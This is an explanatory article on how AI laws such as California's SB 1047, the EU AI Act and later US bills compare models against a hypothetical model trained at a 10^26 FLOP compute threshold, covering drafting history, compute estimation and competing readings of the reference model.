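# Benchmarking AI models against a hypothetical model at a compute threshold

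## What does it mean to compare a model with one trained at a compute threshold?

Some laws and bills on artificial intelligence apply only to the largest models, as measured by training compute. This is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Legal duties apply above a set amount, called a compute threshold, which is usually 10^26 FLOP in the United States. An equivalence clause extends the same duties to models below the threshold that one would expect to perform like a model trained at the threshold.

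To apply such a clause, someone has to compare the model with a reference model, which is a real or hypothetical model trained at the compute threshold. A model that meets either test is a covered model, and the law's duties apply to it.

A well-known example is the equivalence clause in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), or SB 1047. The state Senate passed a version of the bill with the clause in May 2024, but legislators removed the clause in June, and the governor later vetoed the bill. The clause is a single sentence, but nearly every phrase in it depends on a fact about how developers train and test models.

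### Training compute, benchmarks and scaling fits

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which training adjusts while the model processes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, so each token costs roughly six operations per parameter. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the resulting rule:

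training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the 10^26 threshold. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. By the same rule, Meta would have had to train that model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models only the active parameters count.

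Developers can also calculate training compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed the chips achieve and the training time. With 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations per second and run at 40 percent of that, a developer passes 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

Most of these operations go into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a large, varied body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent, using methods such as fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. It has usually taken little compute relative to what it adds. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put fine-tuning at usually around 1 percent of pretraining compute,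 and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of. Yet they cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The share has since grown in at least some models. Erben and colleagues report about 20 percent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* (Pistillo et al., 2025) describes two that developers relied on in the GPT-4 period: MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and BIG-Bench, which has 204 varied tasks.

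A scaling fit relates training compute to performance. Researchers plot loss or benchmark scores against compute for models whose training compute they know, then fit a curve. Loss falls quite smoothly as compute rises, but benchmark scores are less regular. For instance, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic benchmark until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped.

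When a developer keeps its training compute secret, the research group Epoch AI may make the reverse comparison and estimate the compute from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page describes fitting an S-shaped curve relating training compute to scores on each benchmark, then finding the compute that would normally produce the model's scores. For leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI restricted the fit to models trained about as efficiently as the Llama 3 family or better. An amount of compute corresponds to a level of performance only for a given standard of training method. This dependence causes much of the trouble with equivalence clauses.

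### Why lawmakers count operations and then add performance

Lawmakers worry about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, acknowledges that thresholds based directly on capability would be preferable and treats compute as a useful proxy until better measures mature.

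Compute is a practical proxy because outsiders, such as the company renting out the chips, can measure it without seeing the model. It also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Most importantly, a developer can estimate it before training starts. This matters for a law meant to govern training itself, because there is no model to test yet. For example, the bill SB 1047 listed steps a developer had to take "before initiating training", including securing the model against theft and building the means to shut it down. Heim and Koessler therefore recommend compute as a first filter, followed by closer evaluation of the models it catches.

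The objection to a fixed threshold is that the same performance takes less compute over time. Pistillo and colleagues cite research finding that better training methods have the same effect as doubling compute about every nine months. At that pace, performance that took 10^26 FLOP at the start would take about 1.6 × 10^25 two years later, and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss a model trained with that smaller amount.

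Individual developers can also save far more compute than the average. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a strong "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the teacher's compute. Rules that count only the student's training would miss the compute used to train the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, advise regulators to assume a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer builds on an existing model in this way. A developer can also use more compute for each answer once the model is in use, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can substitute for a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute.

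*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes the equivalence clause in SB 1047 as an attempt to "future-proof" the bill by keeping the simplicity of a compute threshold while tying it to a level of performance that does not go out of date. The paper acknowledges that capability is much harder to measure than compute, and mostly cannot be measured until training is over.

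### The May 2024 clause, phrase by phrase

The first paragraph of the bill's definition covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The second, the equivalence clause, covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform about as well as, or better than, a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 on commonly used benchmarks.

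The clause required a "sufficiently large" amount of compute but gave no figure. The amount needed depends on how efficiently developers can train at the time, so the clause would have covered smaller training runs each year. It did not specify whose efficiency to use, although a typical laboratory and one with an unusually good method need different amounts of compute for the same result. It also did not specify which operations count toward the total, which may determine whether a model near the threshold qualifies. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, while the preamble to the European Union's AI Act also includes fine-tuning and making synthetic training data.

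The phrase "could reasonably be expected" does not specify who must hold the expectation, when, or how confidently. Since the bill's duties began before training, the natural time to judge this is the planning stage, when a developer knows its budget and intended method but has no scores. But the developer learns more during the run, and the clause leaves unclear whether a forecast that was reasonable before training still counts once results contradict it. "Could" also sounds weaker than "would". If a careful forecaster gives a planned model a 30 percent chance of matching the reference model, one can argue equally well that a match *could* reasonably be expected or that nobody expects something they think will probably not happen.

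"Similar or greater performance" does not specify how far below the reference model a model can score and still count as similar. A fixed margin in percentage points would mean different things at different scores, because scores follow S-shaped curves as compute increases. On a standard curve of this kind, the increase in compute that raises a score from 50 to 73 percent raises a score of 95 percent only to 98. Two models with similar scores near the top of an easy benchmark may therefore have very different scores on a harder one.

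The comparison model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". "More than" sets no upper limit, so the description covers a model trained with ten times the threshold, and it also covers a bad model. In *Q and A on Proposed SB 1047*, written while the bill was before the legislature, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that if the developer of the Falcon models spent 10^26 FLOP and got something no better than GPT-3.5, obviously no one would intend that to lower the standard for everybody else. He read the phrase as meaning what a state-of-the-art training run of that size would yield in 2024, and noted that on this reading the clause would still work if nobody released such a model that year. He found the intent clear enough, but still recommended rewriting the passage to rule out the weakest-model reading and to name a date, perhaps 31 December. The date matters because, if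 efficiency doubles every nine months, a run at the end of 2024 would match one at the beginning that used about two and a half times as much compute.

Last, the comparison was to rest on benchmarks "commonly used" to measure the general performance of the most advanced foundation models, which are models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. It was unclear whether this meant benchmarks common in 2024 or in the year of the comparison. Benchmarks become less useful as models come to solve them, so the common ones of a later year may include none on which anybody tested the models of 2024. The clause also had no rule for combining results when a model is ahead on one benchmark and behind on another. Mowshowitz thought it called for an overall judgement, and he would have found it too broad if success on any single benchmark had been enough. A stricter provision in the same bill,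 one route to an exemption, required a model to score lower than an exempt or uncovered model on "all benchmarks relevant under" the definition, but the definition did not list the relevant benchmarks.

### Compute that should suffice, or scores that match

It is also hard to see how the clause's phrases fit together. People often describe the clause as covering models that perform as well as a 10^26 model. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* analysis comes close to this, paraphrasing the clause as reaching "a model that can reasonably be expected to have similar performance capabilities" and omitting the quantity of compute. A campaign page for the bill, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, also omits the expectation and mentions only "other models with similar capabilities".

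The clause's wording was narrower. It required the quantity of compute to be "sufficiently large", judged by what one could expect a model trained with that quantity to achieve, not by a score the model later obtained. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* uses this reading in its hypothetical example of an agency determining how much compute qualifies in a given year.

Suppose that in some later year a competent developer using ordinary methods needs 3 × 10^25 FLOP to match the reference model. A company matches the reference model's scores with 10^25 FLOP by relying heavily on a strong teacher model and careful post-training. Its model is covered under a test based on scores but not under one based on training compute, because the company used a third of the compute ordinarily needed. A second company uses 4 × 10^25 FLOP but chooses its data badly and ends up with a mediocre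 model, which is covered under the compute test but not the score test.

Gaps of this kind occur, at least on single benchmarks. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of mathematical reasoning, rose from 45 to 68 percent after specialised fine-tuning that added only about 2 percent to its original training compute.

One can soften the quantity reading. The "it" that "could reasonably be expected" to perform refers to the model, since a quantity of compute does not take benchmarks. So perhaps the expectation should account for everything the developer knew about that model, including its teacher. Then 10^25 FLOP might be "sufficiently large" for the first company but not for others. This brings the two readings closer, but there would no longer be a single yearly figure that everyone could look up, and the softened reading would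 still not cover a model that turns out better than its developer had reason to expect.

The text favours the quantity reading, and so does the timing of the duties, since a developer cannot comply before training with a rule that depends on scores obtained afterwards. The clause's purpose counts against that reading. Mowshowitz, defending the clause against the charge that it was too broad, said that training in the 10^25 range "does not change what they can do". If capability is the concern, a small model that matches the reference model is as worrying as a large one. The drafters compromised by regulating on the basis of a forecast. Such a forecast needs a reference model whose performance somebody can state, but when the Senate passed the clause, no developer was known to have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP.

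## Which laws and bills have used such a comparison?

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in February 2024 with an equivalence clause. The version that the California Senate passed in May had a second one, which compared models in a different way. In June, Wiener replaced the comparison with a cost condition. The European Union's AI Act, which is in force, comes closest to an equivalence clause today, but it compares a model with the best existing models, not a hypothetical one.

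### SB 1047 from February to May 2024

| Version of SB 1047 | Models covered |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024; or likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks; or below the mark on one benchmark but of similar general capability |
| 20 March | Trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024; or trained with enough compute that one could expect it to match or beat a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 |
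| 8 April to 16 May | As in March, but without "in 2024" in the plain compute test |
| 5 June | Trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million |
| Final text | As in June; or made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency would set both amounts of compute |

The February 2024 text of California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" to the reference model on commonly used benchmarks, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A developer who matched the reference model with a tenth of the compute would therefore have had a covered model. People later took the bill's May clause to be this same test, based on performance alone.

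The February text also gave some indication of who would decide the benchmarks, citing "industry best practices and relevant standard setting organizations". The phrase is vague, and no standards body had a list ready, but it would have given a developer or a judge sources to consult. The later versions left it out.

In other respects the February wording was rougher. It required "similar" performance, not "similar or greater", and it attached "in 2024" to the compute test. On a literal reading, a model trained in 2025 with five times the threshold compute would fail both tests, which nobody can have intended. It would fail the compute test because it was trained in the wrong year, and the performance test because it was much better than the reference model and so not similar to it.

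Another paragraph of the bill covered a model with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but "otherwise similar general capability". This was likely meant to stop developers from escaping the bill by citing, or arranging, one weak result. But the bill set no threshold on any benchmark, so readers had to guess that the "relevant threshold" was the reference model's score. The POLITICO reporter Eric He (2024), in *As Congress stalls on AI regulation, sweeping California proposal would set benchmark*, took it to mean the compute threshold instead, and listed models below 10^26 with similar general capability as a covered group. On that reading, the paragraph would have covered small models without reference to any benchmark. The paragraph is easy to misread this way, but the wording supports the narrower reading, since the threshold is "on a specific benchmark".

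By 20 March the drafters had removed the paragraph on uneven scores and rewritten the performance test, adding "or greater" and a condition that the model's compute be "sufficiently large". In the dispute over whether the clause was about quantities of compute or about scores, this change is some evidence for quantities, because the drafters replaced a test of scores they already had. The evidence is not strong, since the Senate committee that examined the March text summarised it without mentioning the quantity.

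In a footnote to the same analysis, the California Senate Judiciary Committee explained that earlier amendments had left in some language by mistake, and that Wiener had agreed to remove "in 2024" from paragraph (f)(1), the plain compute test. The version that the California Legislature printed on 8 April made that change but kept "in 2024" in paragraph (f)(2), the equivalence clause. In the compute test, the date would have excluded every model trained after December 2024, whatever its size, while in the equivalence clause it held the standard of performance at the 2024 level as the compute needed to reach it fell. Whoever removed the phrase from (f)(1) probably left it in the adjacent paragraph deliberately.

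The drafters had removed general capability from the definition, but they added it to the exemption. In February, a model qualified for the exemption if it scored lower than a safe model on the relevant benchmarks. By April, it also had to have no greater general capability than the safe model. The concern about relying on a list of benchmarks therefore persisted, but it now only limited who could be exempted from the duties.

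The equivalence clause did not change after March. The 16 April print of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) contains the version that the Senate later approved by 32 votes to 1.

### The cost condition and the veto

On 5 June the California Legislature published a version of the bill that no longer contained the equivalence clause. A covered model now had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute, at average cloud prices "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The dollar amount would rise with inflation from 2026.

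A performance test joined to the compute test by "or" can only add models to a law's coverage, while a cost test joined by "and" can only remove them. The equivalence clause would have covered smaller training runs each year as methods improved. The cost condition would have exempted larger and larger runs, because cheaper chips raise the amount of compute that $100 million buys.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called this "The Big Flip" and wrote that the 10^26 requirement was effectively dead because of the price of compute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had roughly calculated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chips, and he expected the next generation to be much cheaper. The cost condition is the stricter of the two when 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, as they already did by the lower estimate.

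The May and June texts would have set increasingly different limits. Suppose, for example, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million in mid-2024 and the price halves over the next two years. Then $100 million buys 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and about 2.9 × 10^26 in 2026. If training methods also double in efficiency every nine months, the 2026 amount achieves what would have taken about 1.8 × 10^27 operations in 2024. Under the June text, a developer could stay outside the bill while matching a model that would have needed eighteen times the threshold two years earlier. Under the May text, the limit would have fallen to about 1.6 × 10^25 operations.

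Mowshowitz did not think the practical loss was so large, because he expected the biggest models to cost far more than $100 million anyway. He also argued that a developer some way behind the leaders could have used the exemption under the old text, so the change mostly saved such developers paperwork. This second argument holds only if the exemption worked as he read it, which depended on the same unlisted benchmarks.

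Critics had wanted the change out of concern for smaller developers. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports their concern that the bill would, over time, cover smaller models that had similar general capability but performed strictly worse on any given benchmark. This describes the February paragraph on uneven scores better than the May clause, which had no such provision. But the underlying complaint was fair to both versions, since each would have covered cheaper and cheaper models, as intended.

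In the amended June text, the exemption still relied on the benchmarks relevant under the definition, although the definition no longer mentioned any. Two weeks later an Assembly committee proposed removing the exemption, and with it this inconsistency. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), answers the charge that the bill was onerous by pointing out that it affected only models costing over $100 million to train and that only the legislature could change that figure.

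To keep the definition current, the committee's version would have had a new state body revise the amount of compute each year from 2027, in light of technological developments and scientific literature. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), gives this task to the Government Operations Agency and keeps the 10^26 figure until the agency acts. This would have partly replaced the equivalence clause, since an official would have made the comparison once and every developer could have looked up the answer. But the agency could not change the cost condition. At the prices in the example above, cutting the figure from 10^26 to 10^25 would have added no models, because a run of 10^25 operations would cost a few million dollars, too little to meet that condition.

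Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, he objected that it focused "only on the most expensive and large-scale models", which could give the public a false sense of security, and that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. The June amendment had left the bill more open to this objection, because Wiener had removed the clause that covered smaller models. Restoring the clause would have answered the objection only in part, because it relied on benchmarks of *general* performance and would have missed a small model built for one dangerous task and poor at everything else. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which no comparison between models could have addressed.

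### The EU AI Act compares models with the current leaders

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on providers of models "with systemic risk". (A provider is, roughly, a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market.) Under Article 51(1), a model falls into this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model also falls into it if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides after considering the criteria in Annex XIII that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

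Annex XIII lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the types of input and output, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. It also lists the model's reach, which can make a model eligible even if its abilities are unremarkable. For example, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

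Under Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of California's, but unlike California's, it counts only as evidence, and the provider may contest the presumption.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to do so. They came out two weeks before the obligations began to apply on 2 August 2025. They do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

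A provider has to estimate its total training compute before the main pretraining run. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep tracking its compute during and after training in case the total passes the threshold.

With the notification, the provider may argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones. It should include what it knows about the model's "achieved or anticipated capabilities", and the European Commission accepts "actual or forecasted benchmark results (for example based on scaling analyses)". The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, data, training techniques and expected use of tools, which all affect how reliable a forecast from compute alone is. The provider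 must supply the evidence, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. When weighing them, the Commission also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold.

Suppose a company plans to train a mid-sized model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP while the leading models use many times more. It notifies the Commission before training and attaches a scaling fit that predicts its model will score far below the leaders on the main benchmarks. The company's duties apply in the meantime, because presenting arguments does not suspend them. If the Commission agrees, the duties end when it informs the company. If it disagrees, the company first sees a draft decision and has a right to respond. A final rejection confirms that the duties applied from the moment the model met the condition. Even after a favourable decision, the company has to notify again if the facts change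 substantially, for example if the model turns out much better than forecast.

The Commission does not let providers argue that a model is safe because of its safeguards. Safeguards can help a provider carry out its duties but cannot exempt it from them.

Both SB 1047's clause and the EU procedure use forecasts of benchmark scores, but with opposite effects. A forecast of high performance would have brought a small model under the Californian law, while a forecast of low performance may release a large model from the EU's duties. If the forecast is too uncertain to support any conclusion, the EU provider keeps its duties, whereas under SB 1047 the developer and the state would have had to argue over what one could reasonably expect. The EU forecast is also easier to make. The provider has to predict only its own model's scores, because the most advanced models already exist and their capabilities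 are on record. Before training, a Californian developer might have had to predict the scores of both models being compared.

SB 1047's standard stayed at the level of a 2024 model, whereas the European Commission expects the level for high-impact capabilities "to change over time". As the most advanced models improve, a model has to be more capable to meet it. The presumption stays at 10^25 FLOP unless the Commission changes it through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, as Article 51(3) allows. Without such changes, a growing number of models will exceed 10^25 FLOP while falling well short of the frontier, and their providers will have to rely on rebutting the presumption.

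If a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP matches the most advanced models, it has high-impact capabilities by definition, and its provider's duties begin at once. But in its guidelines the Commission recognised only two triggers for notification, pending a delegated act that adds others: crossing the compute threshold, and substantially modifying a model that already has high-impact capabilities. An unusually efficient developer could therefore have these duties without being required to notify the Commission. In such cases the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A designation based on Annex XIII takes effect when the provider learns of it, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

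"The most advanced models" is plural, but neither the Act nor the guidelines give a number, benchmark or margin for deciding how close to the top a model must be. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), a report for the Commission's research centre, addresses this gap.

The Commission takes a similar approach to first deciding whether a model is general-purpose at all. For models that generate language or turn text into images or video, it treats training compute above 10^23 FLOP as an indication that they are, but a model's actual abilities can override this in either direction. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose, while one trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is, exceptionally, general-purpose if it handles a wide range of tasks.

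### An export rule based on the best open model

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, that used a different comparator, the most powerful open-weight model (one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download). The rule restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, unless they were less powerful than that open-weight model. It did not restrict open-weight models. Restricting a closed model's weights achieves little if foreign buyers can download a better model for free.

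This comparison narrowed coverage, whereas SB 1047's widened it. As open-weight models improved, more closed models would have become exempt. The comparison was with a real model, which both the exporter and the government could run on any benchmark, although somebody would still have had to decide which of the two models was more powerful. Nobody had to make that decision, because the department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, days before most of its requirements were due to apply.

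### The newer American texts

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, which became law that September without an equivalence clause. It requires large frontier developers to write, follow and publish a framework for managing risk. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists Anthropic as a supporter of the bill.

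SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point that SB 1047's clause left open. The heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This condition protects small companies, as SB 1047's $100 million cost condition did, but it depends on the developer's revenue instead of the cost of the training run, so cheaper chips do not weaken it. Each year from 2027, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definition, and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. Until the legislature changes the definition, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model in California, even if it matches the leading models.

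The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, also uses a plain threshold of 10^26 operations.

New York's RAISE Act kept a limited form of the earlier capability comparison. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models that a developer had distilled from one of these at a cost above $5 million, and it defined distillation as using a larger model, or its outputs, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue test.

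The distillation provision addressed one of the main ways a developer can match a large model with little compute. It would have missed a developer who reached the same performance through better data or training methods. But the comparison it required was far easier than SB 1047's, because the student and teacher models both exist and anyone with access to them can test them side by side.

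## What is the reference model if nobody has trained it?

When the California Senate passed SB 1047 in May 2024, the largest models had been trained with about half the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations or less. Epoch AI puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25, with Llama 3.1 between them. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* recounts that President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had already used the same threshold to trigger reporting duties. Anyone applying the equivalence clause in 2024 would have had to project the performance of a model trained with at least twice the compute of any model they could test.

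However, a developer could have trained such a model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, and an estimate that the newer H100 chips are about three times as good. Since 10^26 FLOP is nearly five times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's training compute, roughly 40,000 H100s could have trained the model in the same time. OpenAI may have started such a run in the same month that the Senate voted.

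### Which models have crossed 10^26

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. In a September 2026 summary, Epoch AI lists the training run for Grok 4, xAI's next model, as the largest known.

| Model | Epoch AI's estimate (FLOP) | Above 10^26? |
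|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | Probably not |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Disputable; the hardware suggests yes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26, with a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Unclear |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes |

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released shortly after Grok 3, matters most for a clause that refers to 2024. Epoch AI inferred the figure in the table from the model's benchmark scores. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, it estimated that the company trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September. If each chip peaks at 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40 percent of that, the low estimates for chips and days give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the high estimates give 5.7 × 10^26. At 30 percent, the low end drops to 9 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

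The hardware evidence deserves more weight because Epoch AI says it knows more about the cluster and the length of the training run than about the number of operations. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. But a developer could not have relied on this while the legislature was considering the bill, and OpenAI has not published the training compute figure that would settle the question.

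After GPT-4.5, the best models were often not the largest. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and got better results on many useful tasks by putting more effort into post-training. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. Someone looking for a reference model among the best models of 2025 would mostly have found models below the threshold.

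### How wrong the estimates can be

Leading developers rarely publish their models' parameter and token counts, so outsiders usually have to estimate training compute from the hardware and guess at the details. Assuming 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers can double the estimate, because many chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones.

Estimates from benchmark scores are rougher. Epoch AI takes the median of the estimates from all the benchmarks available for a model. To check the method, it hid the known compute of several models one at a time and estimated each from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If the method underestimated GPT-4.5 by the same factor, the model's compute would be about 3 × 10^26 FLOP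 instead of 6.4 × 10^25, so the two estimates for that model are compatible.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels an estimate "confident" if it should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" if within a factor of 10, and "speculative" if within a factor of 30. If the Grok 3 estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, the model used at least 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and is clearly above the threshold. Claude Opus 4 may be below it, since even Epoch AI's own narrower range for that model extends down to half the threshold.

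Score-based estimates are also circular for this purpose, and better data would not fix that. The aim is to learn how well a model trained with 10^26 FLOP performs. If researchers inferred a model's compute from its performance, using that model as an example of what 10^26 FLOP achieves only reproduces the curve they started with. Epoch AI also declined to apply the method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores may relate to training compute differently. Nearly all leading models now reason in this way.

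### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, clarified that the figure includes post-training.

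A score-based estimate assumes that a developer is about as efficient as the developers of the models used to fit the curve, so it is too high for anyone who has since found better methods. Epoch AI anticipated this problem and gave no score-based estimate for Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, because progress in methods would have inflated the result.

Estimates from hardware and prices went wrong too. Vladimir Nesov, a writer who tracks the scale of training runs, had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which comes to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure, he revised his guess in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. His first guess was about four times his second, and the threshold lies between them.

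Kaplan's statement is limited evidence because it gives no number for any particular model, and "most" leaves room for exceptions. Nesov thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26. An earlier guess in the LessWrong discussion *My picture of the present in AI* was that Mythos might be among the first models big enough to make full use of 10^27. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the matter. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report from 机器之心, says that the company has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold for large developers to 10^25, and that its disclosure supports this argument. Still, Kaplan was describing Anthropic's own training runs, which outsiders could only guess at.

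The same report adds Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 in a single run. If so, real reference models could remain scarce. Forecasters had expected many. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with scenarios from 10 to 80, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median of 81 by the end of 2028. Even if those forecasts prove right, a model can serve as a reference only if someone can show that it exceeds the threshold. The public evidence for this is strongest for Grok 3 and Grok 4, which come from one company and exceed the threshold by a factor of about five.

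### Five readings of the hypothetical model

Without an agreed real model, the clause's reference model has to be a description, and the text allows several that set very different standards. The table below shows how much compute a developer would need at the end of 2026 to match the reference model under each description. The assumptions are that the typical developer of late 2024 is the starting point and that methods double in efficiency every nine months, which makes them 6.3 times as efficient after two years. The factors of two and ten for better and worse developers are invented for illustration.

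| Reading of the reference model | Compute needed to match it at the end of 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The best a leading laboratory could have built in 2024 with 10^26 FLOP, if twice as efficient as the typical developer | 3.1 × 10^25 |
| A typical developer's result in 2024 | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| The same developer's own 2024 method, scaled up to 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 if its methods are now three times as efficient; 10^26 if they have not improved |
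| The weakest model above the threshold, if ten times less efficient than the typical developer | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| The first real model above the threshold, taken to be Grok 3 and typical in efficiency | 7.2 × 10^25 |

The highest of the four fixed bars is about 46 times the lowest. Faster progress would lower all four but leave that ratio unchanged.

The best-laboratory reading is close to that of Mowshowitz, who took the phrase to mean a state-of-the-art run of the threshold size. It excludes botched models, and developers would like it because a higher bar covers fewer of them. But it needs a fixed amount of compute as well as a fixed level of skill, and the clause sets no upper limit on compute, so one has to take it to mean a run just over the threshold. Laboratories also keep their best methods secret, so a rival could not know what it had to match.

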